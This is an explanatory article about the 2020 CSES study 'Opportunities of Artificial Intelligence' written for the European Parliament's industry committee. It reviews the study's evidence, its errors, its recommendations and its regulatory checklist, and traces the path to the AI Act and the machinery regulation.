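# "Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence": the 2020 study for the European Parliament's industry committee

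## What is the study, and why did the committee ask for it?

*Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Eager, Whittle and colleagues, is a study of how European industry uses artificial intelligence (AI), what industry stands to gain from it, and how the European Parliament should judge new EU rules for it. James Eager and his co-authors worked at the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services (CSES), a consultancy, and wrote the study for the Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). The Parliament published it in June 2020 as document PE 652.713. The EU had no general law on AI at the time, and the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had only just finished collecting opinions on what such a law might contain. The Commission proposed one in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as the AI Act.

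### Who ordered it, and what standing it has

The Parliament does much of its detailed work in about 20 standing committees. Clean Energy Wire's *European Parliament committee on industry, research and energy (ITRE)* explains that these committees propose amendments to draft laws, appoint the team that negotiates with the Council (where the member states' governments sit), and hold hearings with experts. They can also adopt own-initiative reports, which state a position on a subject when the Commission has proposed nothing. ITRE covers industrial policy and the application of new technologies, including measures for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), as well as research, space, energy, nuclear safety and information technology. Other committees handle employment and civil liberties. This division of labour explains much about the study, because a committee with ITRE's remit will ask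 first what AI can do for manufacturers and energy companies.

For research, committees can turn to the Parliament's Policy Departments, which provide expertise from their own staff and from outside. The European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees* describes the procedure. The committee's coordinators, the lead members for each political group, decide what they want studied. The department then commissions outside researchers and oversees their work, and the finished study is usually presented at a committee meeting. Two administrators, Frédéric Gouardères and Matteo Ciucci, were responsible for this study at the Policy Department for Economic, Scientific and Quality of Life Policies. ITRE still orders research in this way. In November 2026, the European Parliament's *Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* page carried a new study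 on using "Made in Europe" rules to create markets for low-carbon products.

Studies of this kind are not binding. ITRE was free to ignore the recommendations, and the Commission had no duty to reply to them. Members do not vote on the text or amend it. Under the disclaimer at the front, the opinions are the sole responsibility of the authors and do not necessarily represent the Parliament's official position. The views are those of CSES, so quoting the study as "the European Parliament's view" is a mistake, though an easy one to make because the Parliament's logo is on the cover.

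### What ITRE had already done on AI

ITRE had dealt with the subject before. In 2016 it gave an opinion on the Legal Affairs Committee's report on civil law rules for robots, which identified liability for damage as the first matter to settle.

The Commission then published the EU's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018. According to Eager and colleagues, the strategy aimed to raise investment and get more organisations using AI, prepare for the social and economic changes, and put an ethical and legal framework in place. That September the Parliament published *European Artificial Intelligence (AI) leadership, the path for an integrated vision* (PE 626.074), a study Laura Delponte had written for its industry committee, ITRE. The study was meant to inform the debate on how Europe could benefit from progress in AI. The contractor was CSIL, a research firm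 in Milan, whose project page describes an analysis of the industrial policy tools that would put Europe in the lead in developing AI for industry. So in 2018 ITRE was asking how to promote AI, and specifically which policies would help European firms build and use it.

In December 2018 the Commission followed its strategy with a Coordinated Plan, prepared with the member states. The plan contained some 70 joint actions in areas such as research, investment, skills and data, and was to run until 2027. The Commission presented it to ITRE immediately, on 7 December. In the EPP Group's press statement *Europe steps up on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Michał Boni, a member of the centre-right group, welcomed the prominence of AI in the next EU budget.

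Meanwhile, ITRE was writing its own report. The rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's text) was Ashley Fox, a British conservative. According to the European Parliament's record of the debate (2019), Fox told the plenary that the Parliament had agreed in April to produce a report and had then spent six months arguing over which committee should lead it. That left four months for drafting, and Fox called the delay "a shameful waste of time". Fox also wanted the report to be positive and asked colleagues not to become "a Parliament of Luddites".

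The full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution in February 2019 by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. According to the Parliament's official summary, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, members wanted public money for AI to go to strategic sectors where European industry had the best chance of leading the world, such as health, energy, transport and agriculture. They asked the Commission to check regularly whether existing laws were still fit for AI, and they urged caution about any comprehensive AI law. They argued that "AI" covers too many different products, from simple automation to general AI, so rules written for each sector would be more meaningful to the industries concerned.

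The resolution also asked the Commission and the member states to consider a European agency for AI and algorithmic decision-making. One of its tasks would have been to approve or reject proposed uses of such systems in highly sensitive areas, such as private health care. The Parliament had not really decided how strictly to regulate AI. It advised caution, but an agency that can veto a hospital's software is a strong form of regulation.

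### The White Paper and the spring of 2020

A year later the Commission moved towards the kind of comprehensive law the Parliament had been wary of. On 19 February 2020 it published its two-part *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, which set out options for discussion and had no legal force.

The first half described an "ecosystem of excellence", a set of measures to get more AI built and used in Europe. These included research and testing centres, skills programmes, help for SMEs and purchases by public bodies. The Commission was worried about low investment. It cited figures of about €3.2 billion invested in AI in Europe in 2016, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. It hoped to attract over €20 billion a year across the EU during the following decade.

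The second half, the "ecosystem of trust", was about regulation. Existing EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already applied to AI, but the European Commission saw gaps in it. General product safety law, for instance, did not cover services, and it dealt mainly with risks present when a product goes on sale, whereas software can change afterwards. Some countries had begun to act alone. Malta had a voluntary certification system for AI, Denmark had a prototype "data ethics seal", and a German expert commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. The Commission feared that such schemes would split the single market, and concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

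Its main idea for that legislation was to put binding duties only on high-risk AI. An application would count as high-risk if it met both parts of a test:

- **Sector.** Firms or public bodies use it in a sector where significant risks are to be expected. The law itself would contain the full list of sectors. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
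- **Use.** The particular way they use it is also likely to create significant risks, such as injury, death, serious damage, or legal effects on a person or company.

The Commission wanted both parts because not every use of AI in a risky sector is itself risky. Healthcare is a risky sector, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system will not normally hurt anyone enough to justify a law. However, software for recruitment, or for decisions that affect workers' rights, would always be high-risk, whatever the sector. So would remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance in public places, for example by their faces. Developers and users of high-risk systems would face requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight.

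The list of sectors mattered a lot to ITRE's constituency. The Commission's examples included energy but not manufacturing. A program that predicts machine faults in a paper mill would probably have been exempt from the new duties, while a similar program in a power grid might not have been.

The European Commission opened a public consultation along with the White Paper, originally due to end on 19 May. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the timetable for much of EU policy, and on 27 May the Commission published its recovery plan, *Europe's moment: Repair and Prepare for the Next Generation*. CSES completed its manuscript in June, so it had at most a few weeks to take the plan into account. The study covers the plan in a separate box and includes advice on protecting AI investment during the recovery.

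Other parts of the Parliament were also working on AI in the same weeks. Its Scientific Foresight Unit (STOA), which works under a panel of 27 members and not for any single committee, published a separate introduction to how AI works and why it matters. Boucher (2020) announced it on 26 June in *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*, noting that the Commission's consultation had closed and that the Parliament had voted to set up a special committee on AI in a digital age. The new committee would soon be working on AI alongside ITRE, and perhaps competing with it.

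### What the 2020 study added, and how CSES made it

Eager and colleagues give three objectives. The first was to review the state of play of AI in the EU, including the technology, its industrial uses, its effects, and the relevant policies and laws. The second was to identify the industrial areas where AI would bring the greatest social and economic benefits. Both continue the work of the 2018 study with newer material. The third, which responds directly to the White Paper, was to develop a method for scrutinising whether EU policy and regulation are fit for AI. Eager and colleagues say they meant to help ITRE understand how to examine the new policy and possible future rules. ITRE could now expect a Commission proposal, and its members would need questions to ask about it.

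The study covers the 27 member states as a whole and compares them mainly with the United States and China, with occasional references to other countries such as Japan. It focuses on industrial AI, which it defines as any AI application that improves the performance and efficiency of a business's physical operations. That means assembly lines, warehouses and supply chains more than search engines or social media. The study also covers energy, space and research because ITRE is responsible for them.

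After a first meeting with the Parliament's research staff, CSES held introductory interviews with industry and consumer representatives. It then did desk research, drawing on academic journals, official bodies and statistical offices, industry and consumer associations, research institutes and management consultancies. It wrote three case studies on the use of AI in chemicals, workplace safety and healthcare. It interviewed 34 people and received four written responses to its questionnaire, all four from research and innovation bodies.

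An annex lists the 22 organisations where the interviewees worked. Sorted by the annex's own labels, they come out as follows.

| Kind of organisation | Organisations | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry associations | 7 | 12 |
| Research, development and innovation bodies | 5 | 6 |
| Companies | 3 | 5 |
| Intergovernmental organisation (the OECD) | 1 | 3 |
| Universities and academic research centres | 2 | 2 |
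| Consumer association (BEUC) | 1 | 2 |
| EU body (the Commission's Joint Research Centre) | 1 | 2 |
| National authority (a Swedish regional body) | 1 | 1 |
| Other (StepChange) | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **22** | **34** |

Seventeen of the 34 came from business. The associations represent the paper, chemical and wind power industries, electricity grid operators, technology manufacturers, digital companies and German industry in general. The three companies were Bosch, Orange and Valmet, a Finnish maker of machinery for paper mills. The committee had asked about SMEs in particular, but none of the three companies is small, and no association on the list specifically represents small firms.

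Two people from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, were the main counterweight. The study covers job losses, retraining, privacy and discrimination, but CSES interviewed no trade unions or civil-liberties groups. The mix of industries is also odd. Seven interviewees came from paper and chemicals, which the study places among the slower adopters of AI, and none came from a healthcare organisation, although the study counts healthcare among the leaders. Slow adopters are a sensible choice for learning what holds firms back, but a weaker source on what AI has already achieved.

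Two outside academics reviewed the study: João Mendes Moreira of INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, and Anastasios Drosou of CERTH, a Greek one. The introduction also lists both as experts who carried out the study with CSES. Their review was useful, but it was closer to a check by colleagues than to an independent audit.

The study has 96 pages and four chapters. The first is a short introduction. The second, the longest at 33 pages, covers AI in industry: its applications, the sectors that use them, the obstacles to adoption, how the EU compares with its rivals, and the expected benefits and harms. The third, at 27 pages, covers regulation. It surveys voluntary codes, EU law and policy, and other countries' approaches, then examines how the Commission assesses its own laws. It ends with a checklist for ITRE on AI legislation. The fourth contains the conclusions and 19 recommendations,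 11 on encouraging the use of AI in industry and eight on the committee's scrutiny of new laws. Two annexes list the organisations interviewed and give a timeline of EU policy on AI from 2017 to 2020.

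## Why does the study treat AI as a question of competitiveness, and does its evidence hold up?

The study's focus on competitiveness fits ITRE's remit, which is industry. The Commission had taken a similar line in its White Paper, which describes "fierce global competition" in the field. Eager and colleagues argue, roughly, that AI makes firms more productive, that American and Chinese firms are adopting it faster than European ones, and that investors there are spending much more on it. In their view, Europe has plenty of researchers and strong industries to build on, but turns too little of its research into products. They conclude that it must speed up adoption or it will lose markets and depend on other powers for essential technology.

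The general picture is believable. Several of the numbers behind it are much weaker than they look, though, and a few are wrong.

### From the factory floor to digital sovereignty

Eager and colleagues begin their productivity claim with ordinary industrial processes, sorting the uses of AI by how much they automate. Monitoring automates the least. Software learns from sensor data to predict faults, so a plant can service a machine when needed instead of at fixed intervals. Optimisation goes further and proposes better designs or settings. With control, the system acts by itself, for example by steering robots around a warehouse. The expected gains are higher output, less waste and cheaper maintenance. They should be largest in sectors such as car making, where long supply chains leave a lot of room for savings.

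AI adoption was uneven across industries. According to McKinsey figures cited in the study, around 30% of firms in finance, car making, and high tech and telecommunications had adopted at least one AI technology, compared with about 12% in travel and tourism. Most of the barriers were inside the firms. Only 18% of respondents to one McKinsey survey said their company had a clear AI strategy. Departments kept their data and plans to themselves, and skilled staff were scarce and expensive.

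Small firms also had trouble paying for AI. An industry association told CSES that upgrading a factory can take a lot of capital, which many SMEs cannot raise, partly because they have no good way to show a bank what return AI will bring. Rented cloud services were starting to lower the cost. Eager and colleagues conclude that the barriers to AI, especially for SMEs, are mostly the same ones that hold back digitalisation in general. This is one of the study's more useful findings, and it fits poorly with talk of a global race, because a company that keeps its maintenance records on paper has to digitise them before it can use AI to analyse them.

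The study's argument ends with digital sovereignty, which it treats as Europe's capacity to decide and act on its own long-term future. American platforms dominated consumer AI, American companies were buying promising European start-ups, and chip production had shifted towards Asia and the United States. The pandemic had just shown how much European industry relied on imported components. Eager and colleagues thought regulation might help here too, because if the EU legislated early, other countries could copy its rules.

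Faster adoption of AI and greater European sovereignty can conflict. A small manufacturer can probably adopt AI most quickly by renting it from a large cloud provider, and the leading providers are American. Renting from them makes the manufacturer more productive but also makes Europe more dependent on them. Eager and colleagues want both faster adoption and greater sovereignty, but they don't address this conflict when they compare the EU with its rivals.

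### Is Europe really behind?

Most of the figures in that comparison come from one report. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, compared China, the EU and the United States for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. These are the main numbers that CSES took from it, with the origin of each EU figure:

| Measure | US | China | EU | Where the EU figure comes from |
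|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopting AI, 2018 | 22% | 32% | 18% | Estimate from three countries |
| AI researchers, 2017 | 28,536 | 18,232 | 43,064 | Estimate from the number of AI papers |
| AI papers, 2017 | 10,287 | 15,199 | 14,776 | European total minus an estimate for non-EU countries |
| Venture capital and private equity for AI firms, 2017–18 | $16.9bn | $13.5bn | $2.8bn | Database of deals, with missing sizes filled in |
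| The same funding per worker | $102.4 | $17.2 | $11.2 | Funding divided by the labour force |
| New data from connected devices, 2018 (million terabytes) | 69 | 152 | 53 | Estimate from mobile phone subscriptions |

The adoption figure is the most important one for the study's argument, and the least reliable. In an appendix, Castro and colleagues state that the share of EU firms adopting AI "is unknown". They had adoption rates from a Boston Consulting Group survey for only three EU countries: France (20%), Germany (20%) and Austria (13%). They drew a straight line relating these rates to the share of firms using big data in each country, then used it to estimate AI adoption for the whole EU, where 12% of firms used big data.

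The line fits almost perfectly, but that means little because the points for France and Germany nearly coincide. The printed equation gives about 17%, not 18%, though rounding may explain the difference. Castro and colleagues also did not know whether the survey's mix of large and small firms matched the real economy. They call the 18% an estimate, but CSES left that word out when it copied the figure into its own table.

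This survey is too weak a basis for concluding much from a four-point gap between the EU and the US. China's lead is larger, and Castro and colleagues report that other surveys point the same way. But estimates of adoption vary greatly by source. Elsewhere in the study, Eager and colleagues cite one source that puts adoption at 14% of enterprises in early 2019, and a McKinsey survey in which 58% of respondents had used at least one AI technology that year.

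The researcher count is also an estimate, but the EU's lead over the United States is more certain. Castro and colleagues had counts for the five largest EU countries of the time, and these alone add up to about 33,500 people, more than the US total. However, the definition is broad and includes anyone who had published an article or held a patent on an AI-related topic between 2007 and 2017. The United States had more authors at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, with 10,295 to the EU's 4,840.

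The data figures are close to guesswork. The source for connected devices gave one total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. Castro and colleagues assigned 28% of it to the EU, because the EU had 28% of the region's mobile subscriptions. For data that businesses generate, they used the EU's share of the region's GDP, 68%. Had they used GDP for connected devices too, the EU's figure would have been about 129 million terabytes instead of 53 million. That would have moved the EU from third place to second, and to first place per worker.

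Eager and colleagues misread their own table when they write that the EU comes third on three of the four data measures. It is third on the two totals and second on the two measures that adjust for the size of the workforce. Eager and colleagues also give funding per worker in billions of dollars, which would mean that investors had put $102 billion into AI for every American worker. Dividing the totals by the labour force gives a figure in dollars. The same mistake was already in one of Castro and colleagues' tables, although their summary table has the correct unit.

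The study contains other slips. Its footnotes date the August 2019 report to 2017, even where they cite it for a count of patents up to 2018. A box on health care dates a Canadian company's warning about the coronavirus to 31 December 2020, six months after the study came out. Another passage presents a commentator's complaint about AI as if it were the wording of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. None of these errors would matter much alone, but together they suggest that neither CSES nor the two academic reviewers recalculated the tables.

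A bigger problem is that the study is supposed to cover the 27 member states that remained after the United Kingdom left in January 2020, but Castro and colleagues' figures are for 28 states, including the UK. CSES used them without adjustment. In *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, an update of the earlier report, Castro and McLaughlin (2021) found that British firms received 57% of the EU's AI funding in 2019. Without them, that year's total falls from $3.2 billion to about $1.4 billion, less than a tenth of the American total of $14.3 billion.

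The mistake makes Europe's funding look better than it was, so correcting it strengthens the study's case. Europe's position in research holds up better. Without its 7,998 British researchers, the EU would still have had about 35,000, well ahead of the United States. Its share of the world's AI papers in 2018 would have fallen from 23.1% to 19%, just above the American share of 18%.

### Whether a race is the right comparison

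Castro and colleagues combined 30 measures into a score out of 100, using their own weights. The United States got 44.2 points, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5. After adjusting for the size of the workforce, they put the EU second with 24.3 points and China third with 17.5. Eager and colleagues quote some of the per-worker figures but not this result, so a reader of the study would think Europe's third place is more settled than it is. Funding also changes quickly. Castro and McLaughlin found that by 2019 investment per worker was $12.8 in the EU and $7.2 in China, whereas the study had China ahead.

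Castro and colleagues at the think tank also wanted the EU to amend the GDPR, and they lowered Europe's data score because of the regulation. CSES did not use that score, and the ranking on data stays the same without it. Even so, a committee about to judge new rules for AI should have known that the think tank, its main source of comparisons, was campaigning for lighter regulation.

Boucher's study for STOA starts instead from the idea that Europe should "run its own AI race". On that view, getting the kind of AI Europe wants matters more than having the most start-ups. Castro and colleagues themselves accept that parts of the contest are not zero-sum. Research spreads across borders, and a system that diagnoses disease better can help patients everywhere. A more productive European factory also benefits Europe even if a Chinese factory improves faster.

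The case for focusing on competitiveness is still strong, and it rests more on funding than on adoption. American AI firms raised six times as much as European ones in 2017–18, a gap far too large for errors in the data to explain. European companies also stalled at an early stage. In 2018, 70% of AI deals in the EU were first-stage investments in very young firms, compared with roughly 45% in the United States and China. Only 1% were Series C rounds, the larger investments that established companies need to expand, compared with 5% in the United States and 6% in China. Firms that cannot grow at home are more likely to sell to a foreign buyer.

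Castro and colleagues add that falling behind reduces the EU's influence over how the world governs AI. If so, people who care mostly about ethics also have a reason to care about European start-ups.

### How good is the evidence that AI pays?

CSES wrote its three case studies to illustrate AI in use in European industry, across a range of member states. They do this badly.

The first is about an unnamed multinational that makes ethylene dichloride, an ingredient of PVC. Its product contained six parts per million of unwanted by-products, against a target of two. Engineers modelled the production line and applied machine learning to its live data, which pointed to a combination of temperatures and flow rates as the cause. Each value was within its permitted range, so the factory's control system had never raised an alarm. The company reportedly gained €1.7 million a year: €850,000 from higher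 prices, €450,000 from better yield and €400,000 from higher throughput. The case is a good illustration of how the technology can help, but its only source is an undated brochure from Seebo, which sells this kind of software, and the study does not give the plant's location.

The second case is a camera system at Cisco's UK and Ireland branch that checks whether workers are wearing protective equipment before they enter a work area. The account comes from the launch announcement. Eager and colleagues admit that they have no figures for the system's effects, but they cite the €476 billion that work-related injuries and illnesses cost the EU each year. That figure measures the size of the problem and doesn't show how much the cameras reduce it.

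For health care, the third case, CSES relied on a blog post, an opinion column and a presentation by the developers of a system for predicting dengue fever. These health care examples are from Canada and Malaysia. None of the three cases is clearly from an EU country, though some of Cisco's cameras may have been in Ireland.

The study's examples from drug research are more mixed. DSP-1181, a drug candidate for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered a first clinical trial in January 2020 after 12 months of exploratory research. Exscientia, the British company whose AI helped design the drug, reported that this stage normally takes several years longer. A first trial mainly tests safety, so nobody yet knew whether the drug worked. Eager and colleagues acknowledge that its value depended on the trials but still conclude that such examples show AI can shorten product development, although this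 one shows at most that AI can shorten the first stage.

The study's other example is better because it comes from published academic research. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on 2,335 molecules, used it to screen about 6,000 more, and found an antibiotic, halicin, that worked against several dangerous bacteria in mice.

As evidence of AI's wider economic benefits, the study relies on surveys of what people in business expect. One finding, that AI would make the energy sector 10–30% more efficient within five years, is the opinion of 27 of 51 respondents. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed more than 1,000 executives about "smart factories" and predicted productivity gains of 5% a year from 2018 to 2023, seven times the earlier average. Eager and colleagues use this survey as a stand-in for the benefits of AI, though they note that smart factories involve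 much more than AI. Every manufacturer in the survey had revenue of over $1 billion, so it gives ITRE no evidence about SMEs.

### The life of a forecast: 11–37%

The study's best-known number, a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 11–37% by 2035, comes from a 2016 report by Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services. Accenture looked at 12 developed economies, ten of them EU members at the time, and predicted that AI could double their annual growth rates by 2035.

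Eager and colleagues do not explain how Accenture arrived at its range of 11% to 37%, or whether it reflects uncertainty or differences between countries. This matters because the two ends are so far apart. Spread evenly over the 19 years from 2016, 11% is a welcome but modest extra 0.5% or so a year, while 37% is about 1.7% a year, which would transform most European economies. They support the forecast with an Economist Intelligence Unit survey in which 86% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on productivity. The survey shows that respondents were optimistic, but it cannot confirm the forecast.

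The body of the study attributes the 11–37% range to Accenture, but the executive summary, which is as far as many politicians will read, attributes it only to "one estimate". The range later reached the public through the European Parliament's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a German web page on the opportunities and risks of AI, which credits it to "EP Think Tank 2020". This credit almost certainly refers to the CSES study, because the page's reading list uses the same "EP Think Tank" label for its link to that study (document 652713) and a different label for Boucher's.

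By June 2023, the Parliament was presenting a consultancy's seven-year-old forecast to citizens as its own research. The page credits two other numbers in the same way, though they also came from elsewhere. The claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 1.5–4% by 2030 came from an analysis by PwC and Microsoft. The statistic on jobs came from the OECD. Eager and colleagues report that about 14% of jobs in OECD countries are highly automatable, but the Parliament's German text says these jobs are already highly automated ("automatisiert").

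### The harms it counts, and those it leaves out

The study gives about ten pages to the benefits of AI and fewer than three to its harms. Jobs get the most attention. Besides the 14% of jobs that are highly automatable, the OECD expected another 32% to change substantially. Eager and colleagues answer that AI will also create better jobs and remove dull and dangerous ones. They acknowledge that, in the research they cite, new technology created jobs mostly in medium- and high-tech sectors, with no such effect in traditional low-tech industries. Workers who lose their jobs will typically lack the skills for the new ones.

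"Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence" also warns that large firms could adopt AI first and squeeze out SMEs. The faster adoption it favours may increase this concentration if the EU doesn't also help small firms. On liability, it quotes a 2017 resolution on robots in which the Parliament warned that existing rules might not identify who should pay when an autonomous machine causes damage. Its main privacy concerns are facial recognition and automated decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or a job application. It relies heavily on the GDPR for protection against these. At one point it describes the GDPR as prohibiting automated profiling and decisions, though it later says that consent, a contract or national law can permit them.

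The chapter on industry barely covers general-purpose models, meaning single systems that many companies can adapt to different tasks. It describes AI as separate tools for separate jobs, and its one example of "general" AI is "an advanced chatbot". In the McKinsey survey that the study reproduces, software that generates language was among the least common kinds of AI, with adoption ranging from 5% in infrastructure to 26% in telecommunications. CSES could hardly have known in 2020 how quickly that would change. But the omission weakens the study's argument about competitiveness as well as its account of risk, because counting the firms that use AI gives little information about who controls the models they all rely on.

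The chapter's discussion of harms omits severe risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems or using them to cause mass harm. The closest it comes is a remark that some people are concerned about autonomous systems in factories running without human monitoring.

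## What did the study recommend, and how was the committee to test a law on AI?

The Parliament can't run EU spending programmes or propose EU laws itself, so most of the study's 19 recommendations are for it to press the Commission to act. Eleven are about getting AI into industry, and only one of these, that the Parliament use AI in its own work, is plainly within its own power. None of the 11 has a target for judging later whether it succeeded. The other eight, on scrutinising new laws, are more original, mainly because they come with a checklist.

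### Getting more AI into industry

Eager and colleagues first recommend that the Commission check that its existing digitalisation programmes for small and medium-sized firms work, and use the COVID-19 recovery plan to help these firms pay for new technology. Firms could assess their own "AI maturity" at the start and end of a programme, which would give some evidence of progress, although they may rate themselves too generously.

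Eager and colleagues write that there "may be an argument" for giving AI a larger share of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, because American and Chinese public research funding was higher. The programme was then due to spend €2.5 billion on AI, compared with €2 billion on cybersecurity and trust and €700 million on advanced digital skills. The study doesn't say which of the other budgets should shrink. Taking money from skills would be an odd choice, since it lists the shortage of skilled staff among the main barriers to AI. For private funding, it suggests a European Coalition of AI Investors, an idea from the Commission's expert group on AI. The coalition might help investors and AI firms understand each other, but it is a small measure given the size of Europe's funding gap.

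Eager and colleagues recommended demonstration projects to show industries that were slow to adopt AI, such as paper and pumps, what it could do for them. Ambitious joint research projects would give Europe's best researchers a reason to stay. Public bodies would set an example by using AI themselves, as in Finland, where it helped to produce consolidated texts of laws. The study also wanted the Commission to promote AI for spotting supply problems early, and to consider AI in its coming strategies on medicines and transport.

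The remaining recommendations were about the pandemic, which Eager and colleagues feared would delay both investment in AI and policy on it. The Commission had already promised to spend recovery money on digital technology, including AI, but the timetable for policy was less secure. Industry associations had asked for delays to many EU laws, including any on AI, and the Commission had moved its follow-up to the White Paper from late 2020 to early 2021. It published the AI Act proposal on 21 April 2021, only a few months later than first planned.

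The European Commission also made progress on SMEs, at least in its plans. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, promised small firms free services at Digital Innovation Hubs, centres where they can get advice and try out technology. The Commission also planned to measure each year the share of SMEs using AI, though it set no target. Nothing shows that the study caused any of this. The hubs already existed when CSES was writing, and the new timetable was already public.

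### What was wrong with the existing checks

The Commission assesses its own laws under rules called Better Regulation. New proposals need an impact assessment, which sets out likely costs and benefits, and officials must evaluate an existing law before revising it. A "toolbox" contains detailed guidance for them. A related programme, REFIT, reviews existing laws to simplify them and cut the burden on firms.

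Eager and colleagues found little in the toolbox about new technology. The guidance on risk mentions it briefly, in a point about how hard "unknown unknowns" are to foresee. The guidance on digital matters deals mainly with how a law will affect a technology, and much less with how the technology will affect the field the law covers. An official could probably follow all this guidance without asking what happens when a machine's behaviour changes after its sale. REFIT had a similar gap. The Commission's 2017 summary of the programme raised new technology as a general issue only once, in connection with justice systems.

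Much of the wider argument in this part of the study relies on a single 2018 paper by the European Risk Forum, a group with its own proposals for changing Better Regulation. The examples from the toolbox are more convincing because anyone can check them.

The Parliament had also been slow, reacting to only 17 of 77 Commission evaluations within six months, according to figures that CSES took from the EU's auditors. The Commission is supposed to draw up its follow-up plan in that time, so a later reply may come too late to influence it. Members may still have used the other 60 evaluations in hearings or when amending the law.

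The eight recommendations follow from this diagnosis. The Commission should write guidance on specific technologies and pay more attention to them in REFIT. Parliament should insist on a proper analysis of AI's different risks and check that impact assessments consider European autonomy. ITRE should make sure the assessments cover a representative sample of old and new industries, or commission its own study of the risks in each sector. Another study should examine how the GDPR and the EU's e-Privacy rules affect industrial AI, because the GDPR's impact assessment dated from 2012.

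Eager and colleagues also wanted outside experts to help the Parliament respond faster. The executive summary mentions expertise "from all stakeholder groups", but the recommendation itself lists only specialists in AI, industry and law, which would leave out consumers and workers. Finally, Eager and colleagues recommended that the Parliament's committees coordinate their work on AI, perhaps through a special committee like the one the Parliament was setting up that month.

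### The fifteen questions

The checklist is for new proposals as well as for the Commission's assessments and evaluations. The study prints it as one long list. Sorted by subject, the questions look like this:

| Subject | Questions | What ITRE should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and necessity | 4 | Are the objectives proportionate and measurable? Does the law balance business interests with European values, and will it build trust? Is a law necessary, or would self-regulation or standards be enough? |
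| Risks | 3 | Has the Commission understood the AI applications concerned and assessed their different risks? Has it considered unintended consequences, such as misuse? |
| Innovation and competitiveness | 3 | Will the law help or hinder innovation? Does it consider rules and competitors abroad, and areas such as health where AI could do a lot of good? |
| Fit with existing law | 4 | Does it fit with the rules on liability and data? Has the EU brought its product laws up to date, either by changing them or through new standards? |
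| SMEs | 1 | Does it consider the challenges and effects of AI for SMEs? |

Some of the questions are carelessly drafted. One is about the framework "set out in the AI White Paper", so ITRE would have to reword it for any actual proposal. The question on SMEs, taken literally, covers the effects of AI on small firms but leaves out the effects of the law, which a committee most needs to know.

### One law for all AI, or better product rules?

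The checklist doesn't settle whether the EU should regulate AI through a horizontal law, which covers every sector, or by updating its rules for particular products. Eager and colleagues call this a key issue and leave it open.

An EU product law typically contains short, general safety requirements and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. A manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements. The case for product rules is that when technology changes, experts can often update the standard without changing the law. However, a standard can only add detail to requirements already in the law. Product laws also don't cover much of the AI used in services, such as software that screens job applicants.

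The study's example is the Machinery Directive of 2006, the main EU safety law for industrial robots. When CSES was writing, the Commission was considering whether to change it to account for AI and autonomous robots. Many in the industry thought that the law worked well and that better standards would be more effective than new legislation.

The Commission instead proposed a new machinery regulation on the same day as the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), it had considered leaving the law unchanged, relying on standards and guidance, or simplifying the law without changing its safety requirements. It chose to simplify the law and add new safety requirements, supported by new standards. National authorities mostly supported this, as did consumer and workers' associations. Manufacturers agreed that something had to change,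 but most preferred to do it through standards.

That assessment would have been a good subject for some of the committee's questions. The Commission estimated that replacing printed manuals with digital ones could save manufacturers up to €16.6 billion, about 2.5% of the sector's turnover in 2017. The saving per company implies about 83,000 manufacturers, but the cost of setting up servers for the digital manuals implies 29,000. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks such assessments for the Commission, gave an opinion that was "positive with reservations" in *Impact assessment / Revision of the Machinery Directive*.

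The regulation became law in 2023 and will apply from January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists six categories of equipment that an outside body must check before sale. Two involve AI: safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. A self-learning system that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close would need an outside check. Software that only predicts when the arm will need servicing probably would not, because it has no safety function.

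The EU adopted a horizontal law on AI and also updated its product rules. Standards, the manufacturers' preferred route, still matter because they will supply the technical details. But if they are late or blocked, the Commission can now issue its own specifications. To avoid duplication, the Commission proposed that manufacturers have the AI in a machine checked only once, under the machinery rules.

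### Trying the checklist on the AI Act

ITRE is not known to have applied these questions to the AI Act proposal. The illustration below uses the Commission's impact assessment to show how four of them might have worked.

Was a law necessary? The European Commission compared five options:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- separate rules for particular sectors or problems
- a horizontal law for high-risk AI
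- the same law, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
- a horizontal law for all AI

The assessment's preferred option was the fourth. According to the assessment, separate rules would probably limit risks better in the cases they covered, but would leave too many gaps. It gave no cost estimate for separate rules because the cost would depend on what each law contained. ITRE therefore couldn't have compared the cost of a horizontal law with that of the sectoral approach the Parliament had favoured in 2019. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) had rejected a draft of the assessment in December 2020, partly because it described the legal form of the options but gave too little detail about their content.

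The checklist also includes a question about unintended consequences, including uses the developer didn't intend. Under the Commission's plan, developers would have each high-risk system certified for a specific purpose. Anyone who substantially changed that purpose would take on the developer's duties if the result was high-risk. For example, a company that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants might have to answer for training data it had never seen. A member who asked this question in 2021 could have noticed that the plan suited single-purpose tools much better than general-purpose models.

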